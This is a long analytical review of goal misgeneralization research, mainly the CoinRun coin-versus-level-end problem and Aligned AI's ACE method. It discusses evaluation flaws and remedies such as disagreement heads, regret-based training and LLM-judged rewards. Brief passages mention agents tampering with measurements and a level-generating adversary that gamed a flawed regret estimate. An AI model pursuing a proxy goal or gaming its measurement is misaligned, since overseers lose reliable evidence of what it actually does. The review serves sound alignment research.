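The final agent's competence is also hard to judge. It missed the coin in 28.30% of levels, and the paper does not divide these failures into deaths, getting stuck, running out of time, and reaching the end without the coin. An agent with the right goal can fail in any of the first three ways, so only the last is a clear sign of the wrong goal.

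### Different goals, same coin rate

Taking the coin ends a level, so an episode has four possible outcomes. The agent takes the coin without reaching the end first, reaches the end and then comes back for the coin, reaches only the end, or does neither. Here are invented results for three agents on 100 random-coin levels each.

| Invented agent | Coin only | End, then coin | End only | Neither | Coin rate |
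|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pursues the coin, but often dies | 70 | 2 | 1 | 27 | 72% |
| Goes right, and hardly ever dies | 72 | 0 | 26 | 2 | 72% |
| Pursues both, and goes to the end first | 41 | 31 | 19 | 9 | 72% |

The second agent gets all its coins by accident. Its coin rate is conceivable, since even Aligned AI's untrained baseline collected 55.50%, and a right-runner that survived nearly every level would bump into more coins. But the standard agent had 200 million steps of practice at surviving and reached only 59.13%, so better survival alone probably doesn't explain the ACE agent's 71.70%. The third agent is harder to rule out because it would turn back from the wall for the coin, as the ACE agent did in one of the two filmed levels.

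The "end only" column separates the first agent from the other two, but it would be a poor measure by itself because an agent that never left the starting point would get zero, the best possible score.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek avoided both problems in their small maze environment. They let either object end the episode, recorded which one the agent reached first, and measured skill separately by episode length. A trained agent took about 4 steps on average to reach an object, and a random agent took about 96. Episode length can still mislead, because an agent that plays most mazes perfectly but gets stuck in the rest can have a median of 4 steps and a mean of 200. They therefore plotted preference against skill for every agent, to show which agents with unusual preferences could still navigate well.

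### Why the scores differ from the earlier paper's

The scores in Armstrong and colleagues' paper look different from the earlier paper's partly because the baselines differ, a difference they mention in a footnote, and partly because the two papers count different things.

Langosco and colleagues' rate of goal misgeneralization corresponds to the "end only" column, so it leaves out deaths. Aligned AI counted coins collected, so dying before reaching the coin lowers the score as much as running past it.

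The invisible-coin baseline describes a player that can play the game but cannot aim for coins, whereas Aligned AI's right-moving program can do neither. An agent's margin over that program therefore combines gains from surviving better and from pursuing the coin. Armstrong and colleagues allow for this when interpreting the standard agent's 3.63-point margin, and the same must apply to the ACE agent's 16.20-point margin.

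The "more than four-fold improvement" depends heavily on the choice of baseline. Suppose a competent agent that could not see coins would hit 58% of them. The ACE agent beats that baseline by 13.70 points and the standard agent by 1.13, which makes the improvement twelve-fold. If the baseline were 59%, the improvement would be almost a hundred-fold. The difference between the ACE agent and the standard agent is 12.57 points whatever the baseline, so it is the better number to quote.

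Coin collection rates from different papers are also hard to compare because researchers place the coins differently. Langosco and colleagues put the coin at a random accessible location. Shah and colleagues chose a horizontal position and dropped the coin until it landed on something solid. An agent that simply runs right will collect more coins if the placement rule leaves more of them on the main path.

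### New levels, but a familiar change

Aligned AI ran the final test of both agents on 50,000 levels that neither had played before. The standard agent had also never seen a coin away from the wall, so this was the same zero-shot test that Langosco and colleagues had used. The ACE agent had already explored 50 levels with randomly placed coins and practised on more of them for 100,000 steps, so the test levels were new to it but the change in the coin's position was not.

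In Armstrong and colleagues' definition, goal misgeneralization concerns an agent deployed "out-of-distribution", meaning in conditions unlike those it trained in. Once an agent has practised on random-coin levels, more random-coin levels are no longer unlike its training. The experiment shows an agent adapting to a new situation without being given rewards there, which is useful but different from getting the goal right the first time it encounters that situation. A commenter on Aligned AI's 2022 face benchmark had made a similar objection, that the benchmark no longer seemed to be about out-of-distribution problems.

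How much the head start matters in practice depends on what a designer can obtain. Trinh and colleagues call access to the test distribution "unrealistic for most applications", but they were writing about controllers that had also received true rewards there. ACE needs only pictures, somewhere to practise, and one human answer. This difference matters little in CoinRun, because a designer who can generate random-coin levels can also program the game to reward the coin there. It would matter more if people had to supply every reward by hand.

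Aligned AI described zero-shot success as an aim and called its one test environment "a good start". Kahn wrote that the algorithm could overcome a common problem "if it holds up in real-world testing".

Nobody appears to have published a replication or a detailed critique since. In the brief online discussion of the announcement, one reader wondered how ACE could separate a facial expression from a coloured bar without a lot of prior training, and how anyone could know that it was choosing between those two features. This is the earlier question about finding goals, and a count of correctly scored frames would answer it. Another reader argued that any AI able to do science would notice the two hypotheses and decide between them by running an experiment or asking a human. In CoinRun, it would have to ask a human because the new levels provide no rewards.

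### The missing comparisons

Unlike the standard agent, the ACE agent had extra training, had seen random-coin levels, and had a new reward. The paper attributes the whole gain to the reward. Training a few more agents would show whether that is right.

The extra practice was surprisingly short, at 100,000 steps. Langosco and colleagues ran at least 64 copies of the game at once and collected 256 steps from each before every round of updates. At those settings, 100,000 steps allow at most about six rounds. If the standard agent's network did not represent the coin, six rounds would be very little training for it to learn to detect the coin and steer towards it. Armstrong and colleagues do not give their settings for this stage, so they may have updated the agent far more often. Either way, it is worth finding out what the extra practice changed.

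It would help to compare against a standard agent given the same 100,000 extra steps on fixed-coin levels. It could not receive the game's reward on random-coin levels, because that would reveal that the coin is the goal. If this agent's coin rate also rose to around 70%, the gain would not be due to concept extrapolation. Such a rise is improbable after 200 million steps of the same training. Exposure to the random-coin levels is a more plausible cause of the gain, and testing for it requires an agent that trains on those levels with some reward other than the coin.

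ACE produced two candidate rewards, but the only agents Aligned AI describes after the second round of training pursued the coin or the average of both candidates. Nobody has shown that the go-right candidate works as a goal. The natural test is to train an agent on it for 100,000 steps and count how often the agent reaches the end of the level. This would also test the larger claim that ACE resolved the ambiguity.

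This agent's behaviour should be easy to recognise. On a random-coin level, touching the coin ends the episode before the agent has reached the wall, so an agent rewarded only for reaching the wall has a reason to avoid coins. With enough practice, its coin rate should fall below the standard agent's 59.13%. If one candidate reward raised the coin rate and the other lowered it, after the same practice on the same levels, that would be strong evidence that ACE had separated the goals. The researchers would need to let levels continue after the agent touches the coin when scoring, because otherwise touching it by accident would count as a failure to reach the end.

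*An agent trained with the true reward on random-coin levels* would give a standard for judging 71.70%. It could come in two versions:

- Starting from the same agent as ACE did, it gets the game's reward for 100,000 steps. If it too ends up near 72%, ACE's coin reward is about as good a teacher as the real one, and the remaining misses come from lack of skill or time. If it reaches 90%, the coin reward probably contains errors.
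- Starting from nothing, it gets the game's reward for the full 200 million steps. This shows roughly what the network can achieve when nothing about the goal is ambiguous.

Trinh and colleagues trained an agent of the second kind as the expert in their experiments. They found that a controller switching between this expert and the fixed-coin agent did better than the expert alone, so the expert's score is a reference point that other methods can exceed.

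Shah and colleagues used a reference of this sort in another of their environments, where an agent chops down trees. They rescaled its score so that a random policy got 0 and a policy that always went for trees got 1. The same can be done in CoinRun, with the standard agent's coin rate as 0 and the true-reward agent's rate $C$ as 1:

$$\frac{71.70 - 59.13}{C - 59.13}$$

If $C$ is 75%, ACE closed 79% of the gap. If $C$ is 95%, it closed 35%. The published scores are compatible with either.

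The easiest missing comparison is to run the finished ACE agent again with the coin hidden, which requires no further training. If its coin rate fell from 72% to about 59%, most of its advantage would have to come from seeing the coin. If the rate hardly changed, the agent would just have found a route that happens to reach the coin more often.

### One training run or many?

Fifty thousand levels are more than enough to measure one agent. If an agent gets the coin with probability $p$ on each of $n$ independent levels, the standard error of its measured coin rate is

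$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.717 \times 0.283}{50{,}000}} \approx 0.002$$

The standard error is 0.2 percentage points. For the difference between the ACE agent and the standard agent, it is about 0.3 points, so the observed difference of 12.57 points is about 40 standard errors.

But this calculation treats the two networks as fixed, so it only tests whether these two agents would differ on other levels. A reader deciding whether to use ACE needs to know whether new agents, trained in the same two ways from other random seeds, would differ by a similar amount. Armstrong and colleagues report one coin rate for each kind of agent and no measure of variation between training runs.

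Let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of the coin rate between runs. With $m$ runs and $N$ test levels in total, the standard error of a method's average score is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2}{m} + \frac{p(1-p)}{N}}$$

Adding levels shrinks only the second term. If $\sigma$ were 4 points, for example, one run tested on 50,000 levels would have a standard error of 4.0 points. Ten runs tested on 1,000 levels each, as in Shah and colleagues' version of the experiment, would have a standard error of 1.3 points while using a fifth as many test episodes. With one run per method, the difference between two methods would have a standard error of 5.7 points, so a 12.57-point difference would be only 2.2 standard errors. If $\sigma$ were 1 point, the same difference would be nearly 9 standard errors, and variation between runs would no longer be a concern.

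The evidence on the size of $\sigma$ is mixed. Langosco and colleagues saw the same misdirected behaviour across several seeds, so the standard agent's score may be fairly stable. But more could vary in ACE, including which 50 levels it explores and which two rewards it finds. Ramanauskas and Şimşek, whose maze agents varied with the seed, warn that an explanation of one trained agent may not hold after retraining.

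Repeating the experiment would have been practical. At the speed of Langosco and colleagues' 30-hour training runs, the ACE agent's last 100,000 steps would take about a minute, not counting the search for candidate rewards. A researcher could repeat that stage dozens of times from one starting agent, then check the result on a few newly trained agents.

### A test for recovering both goals

A better experiment would score both candidate rewards before any agent uses them, train an agent on each, and hold out one kind of change for the final test, because an agent can learn to cope with one change and still fail when the change is wider or of a different kind. The evidence so far is mixed. Shah and colleagues trained agents with coins in the last fifth of the level, and those agents then found coins anywhere. Abdel Sadek and colleagues ran a comparable test in the corner maze. In the training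 levels with moved cheese, they kept the cheese within a limited region around its usual corner, and in the test they put it anywhere. Ordinary training did badly at every region size. Methods that raise the share of moved-cheese levels during training solved the problem only in some cases.

For CoinRun, the experiment could go as follows.

1. **Fix the settings in advance.** Choose the number of exploration levels, the length of practice and everything else using only fixed-coin levels and unlabelled frames. Someone who stops training when the coin rate looks best has let the true reward in by the back door.
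2. **Train ten starting agents** from different seeds, and run ACE separately on each.
3. **Score the rewards as classifiers.** Use frames from new random-coin levels, labelled by the game program, and report the errors separately for frames with only the coin reached, only the end reached, both, and neither.
4. **Ask outsiders to choose.** Show the pictures to several people who have been told what the designer wants but not how the candidates were made, and count how often they pick the coin reward.
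5. **Train an agent on each candidate** for the same number of steps. From the same starting point, train others on the average of the candidates and on the true reward, and give one more the same number of extra steps on fixed-coin levels.
6. **Record all four outcomes** on the same test levels for every agent, once with the coin visible and once with it hidden. Add a set of levels that continue after the coin, to measure how often each agent reaches the end.
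7. **Test a change that no agent has met**, with no further exploration or practice. For example, start the character in the middle of the level, with the coin in view on its left and the end on its right.

The change in the last step matters because in every earlier level the character starts at the far left with the coin somewhere to its right. An agent that has learned "go right, and take any coin on the way" could do well in step 6, but in the last step it would run away from the coin. An agent that pursues the coin should turn left. Some will turn and then die because they have had little practice at running left, so the agent trained with the true reward has to take the same test. If that agent turns left and the ACE agent runs right, ACE has learned the wrong goal. If both turn left and die equally often, the ACE agent fails because it lacks skill.

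The go-right agents also need an unfamiliar test. A designer could use the permeable end wall from the original CoinRun experiments to find out whether the second goal on her list was "go right" or "reach the wall".

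## When does disagreement on unlabelled data find the intended goal?

Nobody has published the accuracy of ACE's two candidate rewards in CoinRun. On images and text, where researchers can check every answer, disagreement methods often recover both interpretations of the labels. Their success depends heavily on the mix rate, the share of unlabelled examples on which the interpretations differ. In CoinRun, that share would depend on where the exploring agent went.

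### Six datasets, five mix rates

Daniels and colleagues compared ACE, DivDis, D-BAT and ordinary training on six datasets in which two readings of the labels were completely correlated. In the more realistic datasets, one of the two disagreement groups, (1,0) and (0,1), was much larger than the other.

| Dataset | The two readings | Split between the two disagreement groups |
|---|---|---|
| Points in a plane | Horizontal position; vertical position | Even |
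| Digits joined to clothing | Digit; type of garment | Even |
| Digits joined to vehicles | Digit; car or truck | Even |
| Birds | Type of bird; background | 80 to 20 |
| Celebrity portraits | Hair colour; gender | 98 to 2 |
| Pairs of sentences | Contradiction; presence of a negation word | 94 to 6 |

The researchers tested mix rates of 0.1, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, with three random seeds for each. They ran ACE with lower bounds of 0.1 and 0.5. They scored each method by its average accuracy on both readings, compared with that of ordinary training. Because they used the true labels to match heads to readings, the experiment tested whether a method found the readings but did not test whether anyone could choose between them.

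Averaged over the datasets, ACE with the 0.1 bound did best at a mix rate of 0.1, and ACE with the 0.5 bound did best at 0.5 and above. The 0.5 bound did poorly when the true mix rate was below it. The 0.1 bound never exceeded the true mix rate, but accuracy with it fell as the mix rate rose, so setting the bound too low can also hurt accuracy. DivDis did best at a mix rate of 0.5 and D-BAT at 1, and both got worse as the rate moved away from those values.

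D-BAT's typical gain was small at every mix rate. Daniels and colleagues attribute this to datasets where neither reading is much simpler than the other. If D-BAT's first network learns a blend of the two readings, training the second network to disagree with it doesn't lead the second network to either reading.

ACE's developers produced these results and chose settings by total validation loss, which they acknowledge is less suitable for the other two methods. But a separate group, Benoit, Jiang and colleagues, had already found the same pattern for DivDis and D-BAT in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (2023; OOD means "out of distribution"). They varied how often the readings agreed in pictures that joined a digit to a vehicle. Accuracy fell by up to 30 percentage points when the mix rate moved away from each method's best value. Neither adjusting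 the weight on disagreement nor adding more predictors made up for the drop.

They also analysed points in a plane, where the intended classifier separates the points with a vertical line and the proxy with a horizontal one. At a mix rate of 1, D-BAT recovers the vertical line, while a version of DivDis that trains its predictors one after another finds a diagonal halfway between the two. At a mix rate of 0.5, this version of DivDis recovers the vertical line and D-BAT overshoots it.

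Complete correlation is an extreme case, so Daniels and colleagues also tested on the original bird dataset, in which 240 of the 4,795 training pictures show a bird on the "wrong" background. The labels give the type of bird. The table shows percentage accuracy, and the last column shows accuracy on the combination of bird and background that each method did worst on.

| Method | Bird | Background | Bird, worst combination |
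|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 84.7 | 63.1 | 51.1 |
| D-BAT | 60.2 | 68.7 | 33.1 |
| DivDis | 91.0 | 72.9 | 67.7 |
| ACE, bound 0.1 | 88.9 | 74.0 | 53.9 |
| ACE, bound 0.5 | 92.8 | 90.7 | 70.9 |

DivDis and the better version of ACE recognise birds about equally well. Their worst-combination scores differ by 3.2 points, and the standard deviation for DivDis is 8.1. ACE is clearly better at recognising the background, which the labels were not meant to teach. This matters for recovering both goals because a person can choose between two candidates more easily when both are clean than when one is muddled.

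Daniels and colleagues also applied ACE to language models trained to tell real successes from cases where an agent had tampered with the measurements. ACE beat DivDis on both test sets. On one of them, it came within one percentage point of the best specialised method, which, unlike ACE, used several separate measurements.

### When the true readings have the lowest loss

Daniels and colleagues explain the pattern by asking when each loss is *proper*, meaning that no pair of heads can have a lower loss than a pair that reproduces the two true readings.

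For DivDis, let $p_1$ and $p_2$ be the shares of unlabelled examples to which each reading gives the answer "yes", and $p_{11}$ the share to which both do. The mix rate is then $r = p_1 + p_2 - 2p_{11}$. The loss is lowest when the two answers are independent, which means $p_{11} = p_1 p_2$. Substituting this gives the one mix rate at which DivDis is proper:

$$r^* = p_1(1-p_2) + (1-p_1)p_2$$

If "yes" is rare, this can be much lower than 0.5.

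D-BAT's penalty is zero only if the heads are certain to disagree on every unlabelled example, so the loss is proper only at a mix rate of 1. If the true readings agree on even one example, two heads that reproduce them with complete confidence get an infinite penalty, because the formula takes the logarithm of zero.

Suppose ACE's lower bound for each kind of disagreement is no higher than its true rate. Heads that reproduce the true readings give every real disagreement a score of 1 and everything else a score of 0, so ACE selects only real disagreements and the loss is zero. If a bound is too high, there aren't enough real disagreements to meet it. ACE then also selects false ones, and the loss for these heads rises above zero.

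A proper loss can still fail to find the true readings, because other pairs of heads may score just as well. Daniels and colleagues note that ordinary training is trivially proper because it applies no loss to the unlabelled data.

### A CoinRun example

In a hypothetical example, a designer has 2,500 frames from random-coin levels. In 100 of them (4%) the character reaches the coin away from the end, in another 100 it reaches the end without the coin, and in the other 2,300 it does neither. The two goals disagree in 200 frames, so the mix rate is 0.08. It would be 2 × 0.04 × 0.96 = 0.0768 if the goals were independent, and 1 if they always disagreed.

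DivDis suits these frames surprisingly well. Because rewards are rare, two independent heads would disagree at almost exactly the true mix rate. The correct answers have a mutual information of only 0.0024 bits, compared with 0.24 bits for two identical heads, so the loss strongly discourages two copies of "reach the end". Independent heads would both predict a reward on about four of the 2,500 frames, so the loss slightly favours these false agreements over the correct answers. But the loss is just as low for a head that predicts a reward on 100 frames unrelated to either goal.

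**D-BAT** trains the two networks to disagree on all 2,500 frames, including the 2,300 where both goals give no reward. If the first network has learned "reach the end", the penalty is lowest when the second rewards the character for running through open ground. As in the ten-frame example, only the labelled frames and a small weight on disagreement limit this.

**ACE with a lower bound of 0.1** splits the bound evenly and selects 125 frames for each kind of disagreement. Only 100 of each kind are real, so it pushes the heads towards 50 false disagreements across the two kinds. Daniels and colleagues have another version for unbalanced data, which selects the most likely disagreements of either kind, but it would still select 250 when only 200 exist. An evenly split bound of 0.08 or less would not select more disagreements of either kind than exist.

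The false disagreements would probably include near misses, such as frames where the character is one step from the coin. If the agent got a reward at every such step, it could earn more by staying beside the coin than by taking it, because taking the coin ends the episode.

Even the exact bound of 0.08 could cause errors, because the proof applies to the whole dataset, while training uses batches. Daniels and colleagues used batches of 64 unlabelled pictures. From a batch that size, ACE would select two frames for each kind of disagreement, but about 27% of random batches would contain fewer than two frames of the character reaching the coin. Larger batches would reduce the problem.

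A real explorer would also collect far fewer useful frames than this example assumes, since each episode yields at most one frame of the character taking the coin. Armstrong and colleagues had 50 recordings of at most 50 steps each. If ten of them had included the coin, coin frames would have made up only about 0.4% of the data. The lowest mix rate in the 2025 experiments was 10%, so they provide little evidence of how ACE would perform when disagreements are this rare.

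Frames of the character at the end without the coin may also have been rare or missing, since many levels take longer than 50 steps to finish. If there were none, ACE with an evenly split bound would have to select false disagreements of that kind. The designer could drop that part of the loss, but then a head that rewards reaching *either* the coin or the end would fit every labelled frame and correctly reward a coin in mid-level. An agent trained on it might go to the wall and ignore a coin behind it. Only frames that show the end without the coin can rule out such a head, and an explorer that never reaches the end won't collect any.

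### Disagreement over irrelevant features

Daniels and colleagues concede that disagreement is not always enough to find the intended goal, because heads may fit the labelled data but disagree based on unrelated features. In the CoinRun example, any two heads that confidently disagreed on 100 frames in each direction would get an ACE loss of zero, whichever frames those were.

In CoinRun, the same program generates the fixed-coin and random-coin levels, so most of the scenery already appears in labelled frames that have no reward. A head that rewarded a particular background would make mistakes on those frames. But an exploring agent may get into positions that a skilled agent avoids, such as standing stuck against a crate. If the labelled frames come mostly from skilled play, the two heads could disagree about those positions while both still reward reaching the end of the level.

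ACE's hard pseudo-labels push the boundary between "yes" and "no" into regions with few examples. Daniels and colleagues hope that the boundaries of human concepts also lie in such regions. This is plausible for cars and trucks but less obvious for taking a coin, because the frame where the character touches the coin differs by only a few pixels from the frame before. They also suggest penalising differences between the network's internal features for labelled and unlabelled data. In CoinRun, too strong a penalty could remove the difference the method needs, since a coin in mid-level is one of the new features of the unlabelled data.

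Benoit and colleagues prove that a varied set of candidates may include none that does better than chance. Suppose there are two unlabelled frames, and the right answer to both is "reward". One candidate could reward neither frame, another only the first, and a third only the second. Any two of them agree on at most half the frames, but none gets more than half the answers right. The proof extends this to $m$ frames and $2m-1$ candidates, so 2,500 frames could have 4,999 such candidates.

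Disagreement methods work in practice because networks learn some features more readily than others, so the results depend heavily on the choice of network. Benoit and colleagues tried DivDis and D-BAT with several architectures and kinds of pretraining, and found that using the second-best choice instead of the best lowered accuracy by up to 20 percentage points. No network was best on both of their datasets. Performance on ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition, was a poor guide to which network to use, as the network with the highest score there did badly with both methods.

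The best network can also depend on the unlabelled data. In another experiment, Benoit and colleagues kept the training pictures fixed and made two sets of unlabelled pictures for D-BAT. On one set, a simple fully connected network scored 89.2% and a convolutional network, ResNet18, scored 56.7%. On the other, the simple network scored 55.4% and ResNet18 scored 77.0%. A network that separates two features in bird photographs may therefore fail to separate the coin from the end of the level.

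Adding predictors did not help on the bird pictures. When Benoit and colleagues increased the number from two to five, D-BAT's best predictor stayed at 57.1% on the worst combination, and DivDis stayed between 48.4% and 51.7%. With 64 heads, DivDis got worse. Lee and colleagues did see gains from four heads, but on pictures built from four separate images that each predicted the label. Extra heads seem to help when there are more features to find, but not when the first two heads have failed to separate the features that matter.

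A related problem arises with language models. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava et al., 2026) tested ways of getting a model to classify statements without correct labels for the task. When the task was to judge whether politicians' statements were true, most methods sorted them by political leaning instead, because that feature was more prominent in the model. Combining several predictors, in the hope that one would classify by truth, helped only partly.

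CoinRun may need more than two heads, since Langosco and colleagues found that the critic assigned high value to the end wall while the actor kept going right. With only two heads, both could learn proxies and neither the coin. But extra heads make ACE harder to set up. With $F$ heads there are $2^F - 2$ ways for at least two of them to disagree, which is six for three heads and fourteen for four. Some of these may never occur. On ordinary levels, for example, a character at the end wall is always far to the right. Splitting the lower bound evenly among the combinations would force false disagreements for each one that never occurs.

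### The cost of choosing

A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit, so choosing among $n$ equally likely candidates takes at least $\log_2 n$ questions on average. Aligned AI's two candidates needed one question, but eight would need three and 1,000 would need about ten.

The person can reach this minimum only if each question splits the remaining candidates in half. A frame of the character beside a mid-level coin might do this if half the candidates reward it. If each frame can rule out only one candidate, the person may need $n-1$ questions, or 999 for 1,000 candidates.

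*Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (Takemura, Inoue and Nishino, 2026) shows the same gap between good and bad cases for networks whose outputs must satisfy logical rules. In one example, four outputs stand for the digits 0 to 3, each used once, and each of two pairs of outputs must add up to 3. Eight assignments fit these rules, but labels for two outputs, one from each pair, leave only the intended one. The paper proves that in favourable cases the number of labels needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates. In the worst case, a person may have to label every output on which the candidates differ.

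Imperfect heads make the choice more expensive. Lee and colleagues derive a number of randomly chosen labels that is enough to pick the best of $N$ heads with probability at least $1-\delta$:

$$m = \frac{2(\ln 2N - \ln \delta)}{\Delta^2}$$

Here $\Delta$ is the difference in error rate between the best head and the second best. If the two heads in the CoinRun example had learned the two goals perfectly, $\Delta$ would be 0.08, and the formula would give about 1,370 labels for 95% confidence. This is a safe upper limit. With perfect heads, 36 random frames have a 95% chance of including one where the goals disagree, and a single frame is enough if it is chosen because the goals disagree on it. Going from 2 heads to 100 less than doubles the limit, while halving $\Delta$ quadruples it, so having many heads is less of a problem than having heads that are nearly the same.

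Choosing the right frame to label is hard. Many systems request labels for the examples the model is least certain about. In *Active Learning of Robust Models*, Nishikawa-Toomey, Kirsch and colleagues (2026) show why this can fail. They trained a simple classifier on points with an intended feature and a proxy that usually agreed with it. Its decision boundary depended partly on the proxy, so it misclassified many points where the features conflicted, and did so with high confidence. It was uncertain mainly about points near the boundary, many of which it already classified correctly, so labelling them improved it little.

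A CoinRun reward model that has learned "reach the end" would likewise be confident that a frame of the character at the end wall deserves a reward, with or without the coin. Selecting frames by the model's uncertainty would therefore miss the frame without the coin, the one whose label could correct the model. Ranking frames by the disagreement between heads avoids this only if the heads have already learned different goals. If both have learned "reach the end", they will agree on that frame and it will rank near the bottom.

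Nishikawa-Toomey and colleagues propose averaging uncertainty over groups of examples from the same source, such as a camera or a hospital, and asking for labels from the most uncertain groups. They tested this on coloured digits from four sources. In one source, which held 10% of the images, the usual link between colour and label was reversed. Their best method needed 67 labels to reach 60% accuracy on the worst combination of colour and label, compared with 350 when they picked the most uncertain individual images. Picking individual images never reached 80%, which their best method did with 427 labels.

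The advantage shrank as the two kinds of image became more mixed within each source. In CoinRun, a source could be a batch of levels. If the coins were placed at random in every batch, the batches would look alike, and averaging over them would not help. Sorting the levels by coin position would create useful groups, but only a designer who already suspected that it mattered would think to do so.

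## What do other remedies achieve on the same environments?

An agent cannot learn which goal the designer meant from rewards on fixed-coin levels alone, so any remedy needs another source of information. ACE uses unlabelled frames and one human answer. The simplest alternative is to place the coin at random in some training levels and reward the agent for getting it, which works if there are enough such levels. Other researchers have tried to make better use of a small number of these levels, to have a language model judge the agent, or to let the agent hand control to an expert. All of these methods aim to produce one policy that behaves as intended, and none returns a list of goals.

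### Regret instead of average reward

Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved in their first theorem that training on average reward can end with a policy that pursues the proxy if levels that distinguish the proxy from the intended goal are rare, because failing on them barely lowers the average.

They propose judging a policy by its *regret*, the reward it loses on a level compared with the best policy for that level:

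$$G^R(\pi;\theta) = \max_{\pi'} V^R(\pi';\theta) - V^R(\pi;\theta)$$

Here $\theta$ is the level and $V^R$ is the expected total reward, with later rewards counting slightly less. An agent that goes right has no regret when the coin is at the wall, but a regret of nearly 1 when it leaves a reachable coin behind. *Minimax regret* training looks for the policy whose worst regret on any level is smallest:

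$$\min_\pi \max_\theta G^R(\pi;\theta)$$

By this measure, the agent that goes right is close to the worst possible policy, even if levels where the two goals require different behavior are rare.

The paper's second theorem shows that a policy whose worst regret is within ε of the smallest achievable also gets within ε of the best possible reward on any mixture of levels from the same set. This holds whatever the share of separating levels. A policy that played every level perfectly would have no regret, so the smallest achievable worst regret is zero. A policy within ε of that loses at most ε on any level, and therefore at most ε on average.

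This guarantee requires that the set of levels contains some where the intended and proxy goals lead to different behavior, and that the agent is rewarded for the intended goal on those levels. It also assumes training finds the levels with the highest regret. If training finds levels with slightly lower regret, the guarantee weakens by a similar amount.

The agent must also be able to see the whole level, whereas CoinRun shows only part of it at a time. If an agent must choose between two routes it cannot retrace, with a coin out of sight on one of them, its regret will be about ½ on at least one version of the level, whatever it does. Since the worst regret can't fall below ½, training does not push the agent to reduce a regret of ½ on other levels, including those where the coin is in plain view. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a weaker guarantee that allows for this.

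### How a program finds the levels that matter

In practice, a second program called the *adversary* supplies levels on which the agent's regret is high. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested two existing adversary designs. One, PLR (prioritized level replay), keeps a store of 4,096 levels. It draws new levels from the ordinary generator, has the agent play them, estimates its regret on each and stores those with the highest estimates. The agent learns only from levels in the store.

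ACCEL does the same, but also makes altered copies of levels the agent has just trained on. Each copy gets 12 small random edits, such as adding a wall or moving the mouse's starting point. In the main experiments, no edit moved the cheese, so ACCEL could make more separating levels only from ones it had already come across.

Estimating regret is difficult because it depends on the best possible reward. One estimator used the highest reward the agent had earned on the level. Another calculated the exact maximum from the shortest path, which is feasible in a small maze but not in most games.

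An adversary that looked for levels with low reward would fail, because it would choose impossible mazes. When the researchers tried this in the corner maze, impossible levels filled about 80% of the store for most training mixtures, although they made up about 18% of the ordinary levels with cheese in the corner. The agents did badly even on ordinary mazes. Choosing levels by regret avoids this problem because regret is zero in an impossible maze, where no policy could do better.

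### Results in the three mazes

In the corner maze, ordinary training needed about 10% separating levels, while every regret-based method succeeded with 1% and some with less. ACCEL with exact regret performed well in all three games at every positive share tested, down to 0.001%.

At that share, a cheese-maze run of 200 million steps draws about 1.56 million new levels, of which only about 16 distinguish the intended goal from the proxy. Ordinary training uses each of those 16 levels once, but ACCEL can fill its store with edited copies of them.

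Longer training was a poor substitute for regret-based training. In the game with cheese on a dish, ordinary training at a share of 0.1% gradually stopped misgeneralizing after 200 million steps. At lower shares, even 1,500 million steps did not match what most regret-based methods achieved in 200 million. The regret-based runs took about twice as long for the same number of training steps, 80 minutes instead of 40, because the agent also had to play levels it did not learn from.

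These thresholds depend on details of the games. In the dish game, the agent saw the cheese's position in one grid of numbers and the dish's position in six identical grids, which made the dish easier to learn. When the researchers used only one grid for the dish, ordinary training became fairly robust even at small shares. In tests with the cheese in 122 different places in one maze, some agents failed to fetch it from certain places.

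ACCEL also worked when the original training set had no levels that separate the intended goal from the proxy, provided its edits could move the cheese. A designer who lets the program vary everything doesn't have to guess that the cheese's position matters. But the program must be able to build levels that separate the two goals and reward the agent correctly on them.

In keys and chests, ACCEL did worse than ordinary training when it estimated regret from past rewards. Levels with few chests rarely give a high reward by luck, so the estimate of their maximum reward was too low and the adversary overlooked them, although they were the levels that mattered.

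Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, addressed a similar difficulty in mazes where the agent sometimes needs a key to open a door. Their regret estimate compares what the agent earned with the highest value its critic predicted along the way, and it worked better than earlier estimates. They did not test it on goal misgeneralization. It might well be high for a CoinRun agent that reaches the end wall, where the critic predicts a reward that the agent doesn't receive. But they set the estimate to zero on any level the agent has never solved, to exclude impossible levels. If an agent always ran past the coin on a level, this rule would exclude that level even though the agent needed to train on it.

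An adversary can also exploit a flawed estimate of regret. PAIRED, an older method, estimates regret as the difference between two agents' rewards on the same level. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes an adversary that seemed to tell the two agents apart, pushing harder on one and making the task easier for the other. This increased the estimated regret without revealing a real weakness.

### A language model as the judge

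Nait El Barj and Sautory (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization*, used a language model instead of the game's reward to judge behaviour in new situations. They worked with the original corner maze and placed the cheese within regions of different sizes during training.

The researchers trained an agent for 50 million steps, then gave 300 of its runs to GPT-4 Turbo and asked how the training might fail to generalise. In 80% of queries, the response noted that the cheese could not be distinguished from its location. Following the model's suggestion to vary the cheese's position, the researchers recorded 158 runs in mazes where the cheese could be anywhere. They formed 1,800 pairs from these runs and had GPT-4 Turbo choose the better run in each. Its choices tended to favour the second run, so they queried every pair in both orders and averaged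 the answers.

They then trained a reward model to predict these preferences. On held-out pairs, its clear preferences matched GPT-4's at least 95% of the time, but it reproduced only about half of GPT-4's clear preferences. The agent trained for another 25 million steps in the *original* mazes, with the reward model replacing the game's reward.

The method improved the agent's test reward for training regions of sizes 2 through 7 and size 9, with the largest gain at size 4. There was no gain at size 1, where the cheese is always in the same square. The paper shows the rewards only in a chart and describes one agent per method, so it is hard to judge how reliable the gains are.

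That failure was to be expected even with a perfect judge. A reward model may penalise reaching the corner without the cheese, but this never happens when the cheese is in the corner. The agent needs both a reward that distinguishes the two goals and levels where pursuing them leads to different outcomes. The ACE agent had both because it trained with its chosen reward on random-coin levels.

Correcting the agent late in training may also have limited the gains. Brown and Young found that when two stages of training reward a shared feature, agents value that feature more and learn less about what is new in the second stage. They studied colour and shape, but something similar could happen if the cheese's location was a good guide in both stages.

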